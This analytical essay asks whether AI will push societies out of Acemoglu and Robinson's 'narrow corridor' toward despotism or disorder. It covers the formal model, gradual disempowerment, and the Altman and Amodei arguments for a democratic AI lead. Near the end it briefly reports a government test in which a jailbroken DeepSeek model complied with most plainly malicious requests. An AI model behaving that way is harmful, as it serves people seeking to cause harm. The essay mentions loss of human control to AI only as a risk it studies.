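# AI and the narrow corridor: whether societies must soon choose between authoritarian lock-in and a stable open order

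## What the claim says and where it comes from

The narrow corridor is a theory of political freedom that the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson set out in 2019. They hold that liberty lasts only in a corridor between tyranny and disorder, where a strong state and a strong society keep each other in check. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since borrowed the theory to argue that AI will soon upset this balance, and that whatever condition a society ends up in afterwards may be very hard to undo. People alive today would then have a short time to choose between permanent authoritarian rule and a stable open order, meaning one that stays free, plural and able to correct itself over the long term.

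In *Democracy on a knife-edge*, the economist Dani Rodrik (2019) gave the shortest statement of the older half of the claim, that freedom and prosperity balance on a knife-edge between an oppressive state and lawlessness. The image slightly overstates how narrow the space is, because a corridor has some width and a society can travel a long way down it.

### The corridor and the three Leviathans

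In *The Narrow Corridor*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2019) start from a definition of liberty. People have it when nobody else holds arbitrary power over them, whether a policeman, a gang leader, a husband or a village elder. On this definition, living under a threat is already a loss of liberty, even if the threat is never carried out. Liberty can therefore be destroyed by a state or by the lack of one. Thomas Hobbes, writing during the English Civil War, saw only the danger of having no state. He gave the name Leviathan, after the biblical sea monster, to a power strong enough to end the war of everyone against everyone. Acemoglu and Robinson keep the name and describe three conditions that a country's Leviathan may be in.

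A Despotic Leviathan is a capable state that society cannot restrain. Acemoglu and Robinson call it despotic because ordinary people have no say in how it uses its power; in their account, the killing and the prison camps follow from that. One of their examples is the Chinese famine at the end of the 1950s. In the commune of Huaidian, the autumn 1959 harvest was 5.955 million kilos of grain, which was not unusually low. The Communist Party had decided to collect 6 million, so all the grain went to the party and the cities. A weaker state could not have collected it. Over the next months 12,134 people died, a third of the commune.

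An Absent Leviathan is a state too weak to keep order, provide services or protect rights. The book's example is Lagos in the 1990s, where gangs extorted money from businessmen and anyone who wanted electric light bought a generator or candles. But the absence of a state need not mean violence. The Akan people of what is now Ghana kept their trade roads safe in the nineteenth century through custom alone. Under those customs, however, a person needed a master for protection, and in many parts of Africa a debtor could hand over a child as security. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the cage of norms. It is a pity that writers on AI tend to omit it, because "disorder" in the original theory includes private domination under custom as well as bloodshed.

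The condition inside the corridor is the Shackled Leviathan, a capable state that an organised society holds in check. The book's first example is Wyoming. Surveyors laid out Cheyenne in July 1867, ahead of the railway. By December the local newspaper was advising readers to carry guns at night, and in January vigilantes were hanging suspects. In April 1892, during a war between cattlemen and homesteaders, a special train left Cheyenne with twenty-five Texan gunmen, two dozen local men and a list of seventy people to kill. Lawmen from the town of Buffalo trapped them at a ranch, and after three days federal cavalry arrested them all. Today few American states have less murder than Wyoming, where the yearly rate is roughly 1.9 per 100,000 people. The federal state that achieved this has an enormous army and a great deal of information about its citizens, but mostly does not use either against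 them, because they vote, protest and remove governments. The example makes the theory look somewhat stronger than it should, because Wyoming did not have to build its Leviathan from nothing. The cavalry belonged to a federal state that was already in the corridor.

Acemoglu and Robinson describe a corridor rather than a door because they see liberty as a long process. The state takes on more tasks, society organises itself better to watch the state, and each grows stronger through the contest. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the race in *Through the Looking-Glass* in which Alice runs hard and stays where she is. *The Narrow Corridor to Liberty*, a set of slides for a talk at the World Bank, defines society as everyone outside the elite, and society's power as the ability to organise from below together with customs that resist hierarchy. The idea has a formal model behind it but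 can be understood without it.

They argue that the corridor is narrow because the balance is hard to keep. A state with a big bureaucracy, an army and the right to make law is difficult to contain, and a society that has to contain it may turn on itself instead. This is a good reason to expect few countries in the corridor, but it doesn't show how far the balance can shift before a country leaves it. The corridor's width also varies. According to the slides, it is narrower for economies that run on forced labour and for countries that world trade pushes towards mining or plantation farming, while the international human rights movement makes it wider.

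### Four claims in one

The AI version of the claim developed in stages. In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Samuel Hammond, an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, placed liberal democracy in a "narrow corridor" between despotism and anarchy. He went on to imagine a world after 2040 in which countries have sorted themselves into police states, failed states and high-tech open societies. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) then applied the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, with AGI here meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. One such system could draft a tax law, audit the returns and argue the appeals, each as well as a good professional. They argue that AGI could push a society towards the Despotic Leviathan, by giving the state far better surveillance and control, or towards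 the Absent Leviathan, by giving private groups powers that the state cannot match.

Once a deadline joins this argument, it contains four separate claims:

1. There are two bad outcomes, tyranny and disorder.
2. The space between them is small.
3. AI will soon fix which outcome holds.
4. Someone is able to choose before that happens.

People usually accept or reject these four claims together, but they should judge each one separately. Suppose a country is about to run its police and courts on an AI system. If tyranny and collapse would both be disasters there, but dozens of arrangements would avoid them, the country can replace the system every few years, and offices adopt it one by one without anyone making an overall decision, only the first claim is true. If collapse is no danger because the towns keep the peace among themselves, but only one design of court would restrain the government,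 the second claim holds, at least in substance, without the first, because the room for freedom is small even though there is only one way to lose it. If the towns are peaceful and almost any design would work, but the system can't be removed once it is running and nobody chooses the version, only the third claim is true. If the towns are peaceful, most designs would work, and parliament votes freely on the system in a decision the next parliament can reverse, only the fourth claim is true.

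A narrow space and a short time call for different advice. If the space is narrow but time is not short, a free society needs constant repair and has no reason to bet everything on one decision. If time is short but the space is wide, it should hurry, but it has room for mistakes. People probably confuse the two because "we have very little room" sounds like it describes both.

The 2019 theory supports the first claim directly. It supports the second as well, with the reservation about measurement, and even if McCloskey, in *The statist neo-institutionalism of Acemoglu and Robinson*, is right that the theory confuses necessary with sufficient conditions. It does not support the third. Acemoglu and Robinson had considered the possibility: their first chapter takes up the historian Yuval Noah Harari's 2018 warning that AI would bring "digital dictatorships". They treat this as one future among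 several, next to anarchy and democracy, and conclude that countries will go on differing from one another. They also describe societies entering the corridor and leaving it. In an interview with Nick Spencer, in *Everywhere people are interested in liberty*, Robinson pointed to Germany, which left under the Nazis and whose old institutions came back when the regime fell. (Foreign armies brought it down, so the example shows that a society can recover from tyranny, and tells little about whether it can escape without help.)

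Acemoglu comes closest to the third claim in MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, where he said that a despotic state becomes more self-reinforcing the longer it exists, and counted 2,500 years of despotism in China. That despotism built up over centuries, though, and he named no date after which China could no longer have taken a different path. The publisher of Acemoglu and Robinson's *The Narrow Corridor* describes the corridor as "becoming narrower and more treacherous", which conveys urgency but sets no deadline.

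The fourth claim fits the theory worst. "You can't engineer any of this," Acemoglu and Robinson write of liberty. They illustrate this with the United Arab Emirates' official awards for gender balance, every one of which went to a man in 2018. They contrast the awards with the suffragettes, who organised, went to prison and won the vote. In this account many people act, but no one chooses a path for the whole society. Their closest example of a group making such a choice is the Swedish coalition of workers and farmers that, in the crisis of the 1930s, enlarged the state and society's control over it at the same time. Deliberate choices can therefore matter, but the coalition's had to win over a large part of the population, and later Swedes could revise them.

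Justin Bullock states the deadline explicitly in a short article presenting the 2025 paper, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. He pictures democracies on a high wire with a hurricane coming, reports that industry experts expect AGI within several years, and warns that "the clock is ticking". But he argues for acting early on the grounds that adjusting policy now is easier than scrambling afterwards. This is true of most policy, and it is a much weaker claim than that no adjustment will work after some date.

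### How hard an outcome is to undo, and who holds the AI

Path dependence means that earlier events affect how likely or difficult later outcomes are, without necessarily making any of them impossible. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Poland had a fairly weak communist state and Solidarity, a mass movement that had grown out of a trade union, and it moved into the corridor. Russia had a powerful security apparatus and little organised society, and was, in Robinson's words, "too far away". Tajikistan had a weak state and went towards disorder. All three countries faced the same shock. Their different starting points did much to determine what followed, but made some outcomes harder to reach without ruling them out. Bullock and colleagues also use the term, calling free societies a path-dependent equilibrium.

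Lock-in is stronger. It means that a state of affairs has become extremely hard or impossible to reverse, such as a regime that nothing inside or outside it can remove. Nazi Germany was terrible but not locked in. An imaginary example of lock-in is a ruler whose soldiers and police are all machines that always obey him, and whom no foreign power can defeat.

A window is a limited period in which a choice about governance can still change the long-run outcome. Suppose a government could require a human official to approve every serious decision by an AI system, but only while it still employs officials who understand the work. The years before it dismisses them would be a window if nobody could ever rebuild that expertise. If rebuilding it would take a decade and a lot of money, this is path dependence, not a window in the strict sense. Arguments for urgency often assume a strict window but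 give evidence of path dependence.

In a centralised future, a few states or companies hold the most capable AI and decide how it is used. For example, three firms might run all the strongest systems on their own computers and be able to cut off any customer. In a decentralised future, capable AI is widely held and no single body decides how it is used. Hospitals, newspapers and criminal gangs might each run their own copies. Open-weight models push towards decentralisation because anyone can download and run their trained parameters, the numbers that make the model work. One example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Once people have copied such a model, its developer cannot recall it, so releasing it is itself a small irreversible step.

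Control of AI can be centralised without despotism or decentralised without disorder. Courts and elections can restrain a government that holds powerful AI, which would make it a Shackled Leviathan. A population in which everyone has capable AI may use it to organise and hold the state to account. Much of the disagreement among people who take the claim seriously is about how far either can be relied on.

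Writers on this question hold four main views. Bullock, Hammond and Krier think that AI could shift power toward either the state or society, and that governments must redesign their institutions to keep the two in balance. Others, including Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, see a contest between democratic and authoritarian states in which the democracies must stay ahead. A third group fears both control of AI by a few and its uncontrolled spread, and looks for a middle way. A fourth thinks there is no single choice to make, because the outcome will depend on many decisions by different people, most of which can be corrected later.

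## How AI could tip the balance between state and society

AI could strengthen both the state and society, whose balance Bullock, Hammond and Krier want to protect, but the two are very unlikely to gain equally. The balance can shift without anyone intending it, for example when a tax office buys better software and a trade union's members lose their jobs to similar software.

The effect of a shift in power depends on how each side reacts. Society can restore the balance by organising better when the state grows stronger, but if it gives up, a small shift can grow into a large one. Acemoglu and Robinson's mathematical model allows both outcomes, and it specifies more exactly than their book what would have to change for a country to leave the corridor.

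### The formal model

In *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2022) reduce politics to a contest between the elite that controls the state and everyone else. The state's strength, *s*, is its ability to tax, police and administer. Society's strength, *x*, is its ability to act together, for example to keep a strike going or turn out voters. Both are between 0 and 1.

In each period, both players decide how much to invest in their own strength. Strength decays without investment, because tax registers go out of date and activists get tired. The players then compete for the country's income, and the winner keeps it. The elite wins if its strength, *s*, is at least as large as society's strength, *x*, plus a random number that represents luck and is more likely to be small than large.

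Each player therefore considers how much a little extra strength would improve its chances. It often changes the winner when the two sides are level, because luck then decides most contests, but hardly ever does when one side is far ahead. So both sides invest most when they are level and ease off when one has a big lead. Economists call this the discouragement effect and know it from patent races, where a firm that falls far behind stops spending and the leader then spends less too.

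The weaker side also has a second reason to invest less, because building strength is especially hard below a certain threshold. To collect an excise tax, Britain had to train, pay and supervise officers all over the country before the system worked properly, but collecting more after that was comparatively cheap. Similarly, a protest movement's first thousand members are the hardest to recruit. A state or society that falls below its threshold therefore finds it harder to build strength just when it has the least to gain from doing so.

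Acemoglu and Robinson prove that the model has three stable steady states, meaning pairs of strengths at which neither player wants to change course and to which a society returns after a small disturbance:

- Both strengths are at their maximum. This is the Shackled Leviathan, which the article calls an inclusive state.
- Society's strength is zero and the state's is moderate. This is the Despotic Leviathan.
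- The state's strength is zero and society's is moderate. This is the Absent Leviathan, which the article calls a weak state.

The model's least intuitive result is that the despotic state ends up weaker than the shackled one, because rulers who face no resistance have less reason to build up the state.

Which steady state a society reaches depends on where it starts. The article gives the examples of Prussia, Switzerland and Montenegro, which in its account differed only modestly around 1600. War pushed all three towards a stronger state, but with different results. Prussia's ruler, Frederick William, needed money for an army and had to bargain for it with the Estates, the assemblies that represented his subjects. In 1653 they granted him 530,000 thalers over six years and let him collect the money himself. With his own collectors he could soon tax without their consent, and by 1659 the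 Estates had retreated to local business. The Swiss cantons had assemblies and often swore oaths to help one another, and the threat of war with the Habsburgs led them to build a common state that they controlled. Montenegro's clans fought the Ottomans for generations without accepting a state at all. When Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, several clans revolted, and in 1860 a member of one of them killed him.

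### A worked illustration

The following example shows how cheaper surveillance could have the same kind of effect. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real country. They come from a simulation by Acemoglu and Robinson (2017), in *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, an earlier version of the same work. (The settings printed in the 2022 article seem to contain a slip: at equal strength, extra strength would be worth 0.6 and upkeep would cost 0.65, so no Shackled Leviathan could last.)

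With the 2017 settings, the two strengths grow as follows:

growth of *x* = *h* / 6.5 − 0.1

growth of *s* = *h* / 6 − 0.1

Here *h* is the value of a little extra strength. It equals ½(1 + cos π(*s* − *x*)), which is 1 when state and society are equally strong and falls to 0 when the gap between them is 1. The numbers 6.5 and 6 reflect how hard it is to build strength, and 0.1 is the decay. If society's strength is below 0.35, or the state's is below 0.40, the shortfall is subtracted from that side's *h*. Investment cannot be negative, and both strengths stay between 0 and 1.

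Suppose society starts at 0.45 and the state at 0.70. The gap is 0.25, so *h* is about 0.85. Society grows by 0.031 per unit of time and the state by 0.042. The state's lead widens a little, and the state reaches its maximum of 1 when society is at about 0.66. At that gap society still gains from investing, so it keeps growing until it also reaches 1.

Suppose AI halves the state's costs, because software reviews the camera footage and tax returns that officials used to read. The 6 falls to 3, and the state at first grows by 0.185, more than four times as fast as before. Society also keeps growing at first, reaching about 0.47. By then the gap between them has passed 0.40, beyond which extra strength is no longer worth its upkeep, and people begin to let their organisations decline. Once society's strength drops below 0.35, the extra costs set in and it falls to zero. The state then falls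 from its peak to 0.63, because it no longer has a society to contend with.

| Start (society, state) | Change in costs | End (society, state) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.70 | none | 1, 1: Shackled |
| 0.45, 0.70 | state's halve | 0, 0.63: Despotic |
| 0.60, 0.70 | state's halve | 1, 1: Shackled |
| 0.45, 0.70 | both halve | 1, 1: Shackled |
| 0.80, 0.35 | none | 0.40, 0: Absent |
| 0.80, 0.35 | state's halve | 1, 1: Shackled |

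A fall of a little over 5 per cent in the state's costs tips the society that starts at 0.45 into despotism, while the one that starts at 0.60 avoids despotism even after a fall of 50 per cent. The danger of a given surveillance system therefore depends heavily on how well organised people are when it arrives. The same system can also rescue a country whose state is too weak to function, as the last row shows. These results count against claims that AI surveillance always leads towards tyranny or always makes government better.

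### How AI changes the weights

Bullock and colleagues give other reasons why the corridor is narrow, besides the difficulty of containing a strong state. The state and society both keep trying to expand. The right balance differs from country to country, so a country can't simply copy Switzerland. Technology also shifts the balance from outside. They describe free societies as "meta-stable", like a ball in a shallow dip that rolls back after a small push but rolls away after a large one.

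The growth of factory work is a historical precedent. Van Noort argued that manufacturing employment helped democracy by making mass protest both more likely and more expensive to suppress. Governments adapted with social security and collective bargaining. The precedent is encouraging because free societies survived a very large shift in power. It is also a reason to worry about AI, because factories strengthened ordinary people by gathering them in places where employers needed them, and AI could reduce that need.

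The clearest example Bullock and colleagues give of what AI adds is legibility, the political scientist James C. Scott's term for how easily a state can see what its people are doing. Birth registers and financial reports make a society more legible, and AI could do the same for almost everything that leaves a record. They illustrate this with rolling stops, where a driver slows at a stop sign without halting. Police mostly ignore these at empty junctions, but in 2022 the American road safety regulator had Tesla recall driving software that had learned the habit from human drivers. Once a machine records each small offence, the authorities can punish all of them, and laws that people tolerated because officers used common sense become oppressive.

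People can also use AI to hide from the state, with false identities or financial structures too complicated for an inspector to follow, and billions of software agents may produce more activity than any agency can monitor. Bullock and colleagues expect an arms race between the state and those evading it. But evading the state is different from controlling it. Society's strength in the formal model is its ability to act together, which does not increase when a smuggler encrypts his messages.

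They trace the effects on government through three channels. The first is discretion, an official's room to judge a case. So far agencies have mostly automated simple decisions, sometimes with bad results. The American tax authority's automated system selects returns that claim a tax credit for low earners, partly because those returns are simple enough for it to handle, and Black single mothers have faced disproportionate audits as a result. AGI could judge context better and could also handle the complicated returns of the rich. But an AI system cannot be punished, a fault in one widely used model would appear in many agencies at once, and it is unclear whether such a system would have a human official's loyalty to the public. Human officials can refuse an order or talk to a journalist, which restrains the state in a small but real way.

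The second channel is the structure of the bureaucracy. In a traditional welfare office, caseworkers meet applicants and decide their cases. In what Bullock and colleagues call a system-level bureaucracy, a central computer system applies the rules and hardly any staff meet applicants. AGI would let governments run far more of their work this way. They argue that very few people would then make the decisions, unless somebody deliberately builds in other points of control. I think this is their most convincing point, because the change would follow from ordinary cost-cutting.

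The third channel is democratic feedback, or how citizens tell a government what to do. Researchers have begun to test "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that could answer consultations or even vote for them. An accurate twin would give a busy person a say on hundreds of questions. Bullock and colleagues also warn that whoever trains the twins could distort the result, and that people who leave politics to a proxy may lose some of their dignity. Citizens may also become weaker as a group, because if people learn to act together mainly by doing it, those who always rely on twins will be out of practice when they need to protest in public.

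Hammond expects the state to weaken relative to society first. In the second part of *AI and Leviathan*, on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation, he ties the size of government to monitoring costs. He cites Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that the US federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railways and the telegraph made it easier for politicians to supervise distant officials. AI should have the same effect, but in a liberal democracy the law limits how the government can use it. Hammond imagines a nearly perfect lie detector. The Fifth Amendment would let a defendant refuse the test, while an employer could secretly record a worker's face and run it anyway. Companies also adopt AI faster than ministries do. Liberal governments would therefore weaken relative to everyone else, and some of their work would pass to private groups or go undone. Rulers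 who noticed that they were losing control would be tempted to respond with a totalitarian crackdown.

This sequence, from an Absent Leviathan to a Despotic one, is plausible, and it usefully corrects accounts that treat the state as the only danger. But Hammond counts every power outside the government as a gain for society. An employer who can read his workers' faces is stronger against the state, but his workers are less free. This is a loss under Acemoglu and Robinson's definition of liberty, which covers domination by anyone. The formal model has only two players, so it cannot represent a company that can both dominate people and defy the government, which is a serious gap in a theory about AI.

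Bullock and colleagues propose remedies meant to both strengthen and restrain the state. Agencies would combine AI systems with human officials who keep real authority over them. Privacy-enhancing technologies would let an agency analyse encrypted data without reading anyone's file, and a legal procedure would allow it to look further in defined cases. Identity systems would reveal only as much about a person as a transaction needs. Regulation would adapt as AI systems change, and governments would try out new forms of participation locally before relying on them. Bullock and colleagues cite Community Notes on the social network X as an existing model. Users attach corrections to posts, and a published algorithm favours those that people of different political leanings find helpful. Hammond adds that governments must use AI themselves and give up functions that it makes obsolete.

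Most of these measures are sensible, but nearly all require a government to limit its own power. In the formal model, an elite never does that voluntarily; only resistance limits it. The safeguards would therefore work best in the countries that need them least, where society is still strong enough to insist on them.

### When the state no longer needs its people

Society can lose weight even if no government abuses AI. Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Votes and courts, they argue, are only part of the reason why states serve their people. States have also needed people to work, pay taxes, staff the offices and fight. A government that treated its population too badly lost revenue and cooperation. If AI does most of this work, the need disappears, and with it a restraint that no constitution mentions. (A ruler whose soldiers and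 police were machines would lose one more reason for caution.)

In this account, the same thing happens in the economy and in culture, and each loss makes the others worse. Companies that don't need human workers or customers to make money can lobby for laws that suit them, and people who depend on those companies for news and advice find it harder to organise against them. This can happen without anyone seizing power or any AI system disobeying. Ministries and firms replace people because machines are cheaper, and after some decades people can still vote but have little other bargaining power.

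Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model leaves out this dependence. In that model, a country's income does not depend on society's strength, so the elite needs nothing from the people it defeats. In a more general version, society's strength can add to income, and AI could reduce that contribution. But even this version does not include the possibility that a strike empties the treasury. Kulveit and colleagues therefore add a mechanism to the corridor theory, and it makes the outlook worse.

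History gives it some support. The Prussian Estates had influence while Frederick William needed their consent to raise money, and lost it once he had his own tax collectors. The political scientist Jeffrey Herbst, whose work Acemoglu and Robinson discuss, argued that African states which raise little tax have little reason to negotiate with their citizens. Oil states are similar, although Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. State income that does not depend on the population's work seems most dangerous where institutions are already weak when it arrives.

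One objection is that if AI systems faithfully serve their users, citizens will also have excellent advisers that can warn them about a bad law and help them fight it. This is a good answer to the worry that people would fail to notice what was happening. It is a weaker answer to the loss of leverage, because even with excellent advice, workers who have already been dismissed can put little pressure on their employer by striking.

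Another objection is that people could live from ownership instead of work. A country might give every citizen a share in its AI companies, or tax those companies and pay citizens a dividend. Either would solve the problem of income. But a share is worth something only while a state enforces the owner's rights, and the argument is about what reason the state would have to keep enforcing them.

Democracies also support many people who do no paid work, and most treat pensioners rather well. Defenders of the argument can reply that pensioners have working children and live in states that still depend on other people's labour, so their good treatment does not prove that votes alone would be enough. But it does suggest that votes and moral habits matter more than a strict bargaining theory implies.

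The hardest objection to answer seems to be that people would lose their bargaining power over years, and while they still had most of it, they could use it to secure constitutional rights or public ownership. Swedish workers and farmers did something comparable in the 1930s. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that the same process weakens the parties, unions and newspapers through which people would react, and that competition puts countries that slow down at a disadvantage. These obstacles make a successful reaction harder but not impossible, so *Gradual Disempowerment* is better read as describing a pressure than as forecasting an inevitable outcome.

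### How much weight the corridor theory can bear

These arguments rely on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, but its mathematics does not establish that the corridor is narrow. The boundaries between the three ranges have no general formula, and Acemoglu and Robinson find them by simulation. In their worked example, a society with a strength of 0.70 reaches the Shackled Leviathan from any state strength between about 0.33 and 1, which is two thirds of the possible values. Other settings would give a much thinner corridor. Finding out which settings fit Brazil or France would require measuring how fast organisations decay there and the resources needed to build them, which neither version of the paper attempts.

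The lack of measurement also makes the theory hard to refute. Acemoglu and Robinson insist that it makes testable predictions. One is that states build the most capacity where state and society start out roughly balanced. Another, which Acemoglu applied to China, is that despotism becomes harder to leave the longer it lasts. A third is that if two countries have equally strong societies, the same push in the state's favour is more likely to produce despotism in the one whose state was stronger to begin with. Testing these predictions requires a measure of a country's starting position that does not rely on what happened later, but the case studies largely rely on judgement to place countries. Acemoglu and Robinson call it "plausible" that Prussia began in or near the range of the Shackled Leviathan before war forced it out. If Prussia had become a republic, they could have used the same theory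 to explain that equally well.

The evidence that shackled states are stronger is thin. Around 1860 the Prussian state took about 5 per cent of national income in tax, while the Swiss federal government took 1.8 per cent. Most Swiss taxes were local, but Acemoglu and Robinson found no historical figures for the cantons, so they estimated a Swiss total of about 10 per cent from the ratio of local to federal taxes in data that begin in 1965. The estimate may well be right, but the comparison depends on it, and it is more than five times the recorded federal figure. They also support their claim by comparing the courts, since Swiss communes elected their magistrates while landowners controlled local justice in much of Prussia.

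In the basic model, the three ranges lie side by side with the Shackled Leviathan in the middle, so a country should not be able to pass between despotism and statelessness without crossing it. In the 2017 version, Acemoglu and Robinson concede that several pre-modern societies did pass directly from one to the other. They modify the model so that costs depend on relative strength. The middle range then disappears when state and society are both very weak, which allows direct transitions. The modification is reasonable, and it shows that the shape of the corridor depends on assumptions that can change when the evidence requires it.

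The older rival theory, which the article associates with Samuel Huntington and Francis Fukuyama, is that a strong state comes first and democracy later. South Korea and Taiwan look like examples, since both built capable states under dictatorships and became democracies from the late 1980s. Acemoglu and Robinson can answer that both countries must have been close enough to the corridor for protest to move them into it, but this again raises the problem of measuring how close a country is.

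For arguments about AI, the model's most important weakness is that its three outcomes depend on both players caring mostly about the near future. Acemoglu and Robinson prove that if the players are patient enough, despotism and statelessness both vanish as stable outcomes, because a defeated society will accept years of hard organising for later gains. In the 2017 simulation, the full three-outcome pattern holds only at discount rates above 60 per unit of time, while a strength that nobody maintains takes ten units to decay from 1 to 0. Taken literally, the players look ahead about one six-hundredth of the time that a neglected state takes to disappear. Acemoglu and Robinson defend the assumption of impatience on the ground that ruling families die out and states get conquered. That defence fits a seventeenth-century prince better than a modern civil rights movement, and the trap in the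 worked example therefore results partly from the players' assumed short-sightedness.

These objections give reason to doubt any claim that AI is about to push a country over a known edge of the corridor. They don't refute the basic observations that unchecked states and absent states both destroy liberty, and that technology can change how easily people check a state.

### What would show that the corridor is widening

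AI could also widen the corridor. With the original costs, a society at 0.40 facing a state at 0.90 slides into despotism. If the costs of both sides halve, it reaches the Shackled Leviathan instead, because society can now keep up even when it starts further behind. It therefore matters whether organising and investigating officials become easier at about the same rate as governing and spying.

In the late 2010s, Brazilian volunteers ran a program called Rosie, which searched the expense claims of members of Congress for suspicious items and published them on Twitter. Capable AI could let a local newspaper do the same with every contract a city signs. It could also help a tenant contest an automated decision, or a small union read an employer's accounts. If such tools spread widely among people without money or technical training, that would be evidence for a wider corridor.

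Discovering wrongdoing would not be enough on its own. Bullock and colleagues describe a government system that identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no procedure for acting on the warnings. Citizens who use AI to find wrongdoing will often be in a worse position, since they cannot open a case themselves. It would be better evidence of a shift in the balance if officials exposed by outsiders lost their posts more often than before, if courts overturned more automated decisions when people challenged them, and if governments kept publishing the records needed for this checking once citizens had become good at reading them.

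## The view that democracies must lead

OpenAI's Sam Altman argued in the *Washington Post* in July 2024 that the world faced "a strategic choice" about AI (quoted in AllSides, *OpenAI CEO*, 2024). In his view, either the United States and its allies would build a global AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments would use AI to cement and expand their power. He wrote, "There is no third option" (quoted in Ma, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, 2024).

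Altman saw two reasons to hurry. America was ahead, but authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake it, and China planned to lead the world in AI by 2030. Such a government, if it took the lead, could also force foreign companies to hand over their users' data and build new cyberweapons to use against other countries. He wanted an American-led coalition to tighten security, build far more data centres and power plants, set rules for exports and foreign investment, and create bodies to write international norms, modelled partly on ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names.

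In July 2026 The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* still described this division as Altman's preferred way to frame the contest. But in September he named two catastrophes to avoid, which were humanity losing control to AI and extraordinary power in too few hands. He did not include a Chinese victory. Avoiding both catastrophes, he wrote, meant "walking a narrow middle path" on which no single country or laboratory gains outsized power, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. In an October interview, summarised in Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), he still wanted America to lead but disliked chip controls that would benefit only Americans. However, a middle path between two dangers is a third option, and a rule against any country gaining outsized power would have to apply to the United States too.

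### Amodei's coalition

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the argument in more detail in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He wrote that building AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, he expected a "bipolar world", in which China might pull ahead by putting more people and money into military uses. If it could not, only America and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time, and they might make their lead last because AI can help build better AI. He concluded that well-enforced export controls were the most important factor in determining which of these worlds would result.

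A year later, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* described what a government could do with such AI. A ruler with swarms of autonomous drones would not need soldiers who might refuse his orders. He could also use AI to read every message in the country, gradually change each citizen's opinions through a personal AI companion, and plan his overall strategy. Amodei ranked the Chinese Communist Party first among the groups he feared most, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. He therefore argued that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic rivals. He ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home.

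In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed a coalition whose members would share chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to adversaries. Members would defend one another, and each would have to reject using AI for repression. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit any country that met its standards, ideally growing to include the whole world. For domestic policy, he suggested that courts or legislators should be able to stop autonomous weapons, that police should not have such weapons, and that anyone facing government action should have AI as capable as the AI the government uses against them.

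Altman and Amodei would both sell American AI to friendly countries, and they differ less than is often suggested. The Next Web, for example, presents Altman as wanting to spread AI abroad and Amodei as wanting to withhold it. But Altman's 2024 plan included export controls, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, recommends promoting American AI around the world.

They differ on what should come first. Altman sees spreading AI as a protection in itself. In the October interview, he said the technology has to be "democratized" and the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for its benefits, according to Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026). Amodei makes access to the supply chain a reward for joining the coalition. He compares selling chips to Beijing to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that an American company made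 the missile casings.

Altman also doubts that blocking hardware can work in the long run, because a trained model can cross a border over the internet. This argument is incomplete, because running millions of copies of a stolen model still takes an enormous number of chips.

### The argument in four premises

Reduced to its parts, the argument is as follows:

1. The country with the most capable AI will have a decisive advantage over the others.
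2. The leader will set the rules by which everyone uses AI.
3. Democracies would use the lead better than authoritarian states.
4. Democracies can get a lead and hold it.

If all four premises are true, democracies have a very strong reason to seek the lead, though that would not justify every way of getting it. Some of the premises are better supported than others.

For the first premise, Amodei asks readers to imagine a data centre as a country of 100 million geniuses, with ten million working on weapons research and another ten million making drones. A nation without such AI, or three years behind, could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. A country that is losing can threaten to use nuclear weapons, but Amodei replies that AI might find a rival's nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. It might also let one state take over another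 through surveillance and propaganda, without giving the target a clear moment to make its nuclear threat. He admits that all this may prove impossible. The possibility is a reason not to fall far behind, but it doesn't show that a lead would be decisive. Leading also carries a danger, since a nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might be tempted to strike first.

The lead would also be shorter than the comparison suggests, since Anthropic hopes for 12 to 24 months, not three years. Anthropic concedes that "race" is misleading because there is no finish line. It also concedes that a country with slightly weaker AI could come out ahead by adopting it faster. Both concessions are sensible, and both weaken the first premise. Amodei can answer that a year's lead will be worth far more once AI does most AI research. Whether that happens is probably the biggest factual question in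 the argument.

The second premise holds better for products than for politics. If foreign hospitals run on American models, American companies will decide much about how those models treat patients' data. But the United States led the development of the internet, and China still built a heavily censored network of its own. ICANN could keep domain names working everywhere, but it had no say over what a government blocked.

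A lead in AI may not even win the market. In Anthropic's less hopeful scenario for 2028, Chinese companies sell cheap, adequate AI across much of the developing world although American models remain slightly better. Amodei himself thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome inside China. A democratic lead could help protect Taiwan from conquest without changing the government that people in Shanghai live under.

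A good deal of evidence supports the third premise. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where the Chinese security services use facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance to repress ethnic minorities on a scale that human officers alone could not manage. It also cites a test of a DeepSeek model by CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, the model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for American comparison models. The test is weaker evidence for this premise than Xinjiang, because it compares how carefully companies trained their models and reveals little about what governments would do with them.

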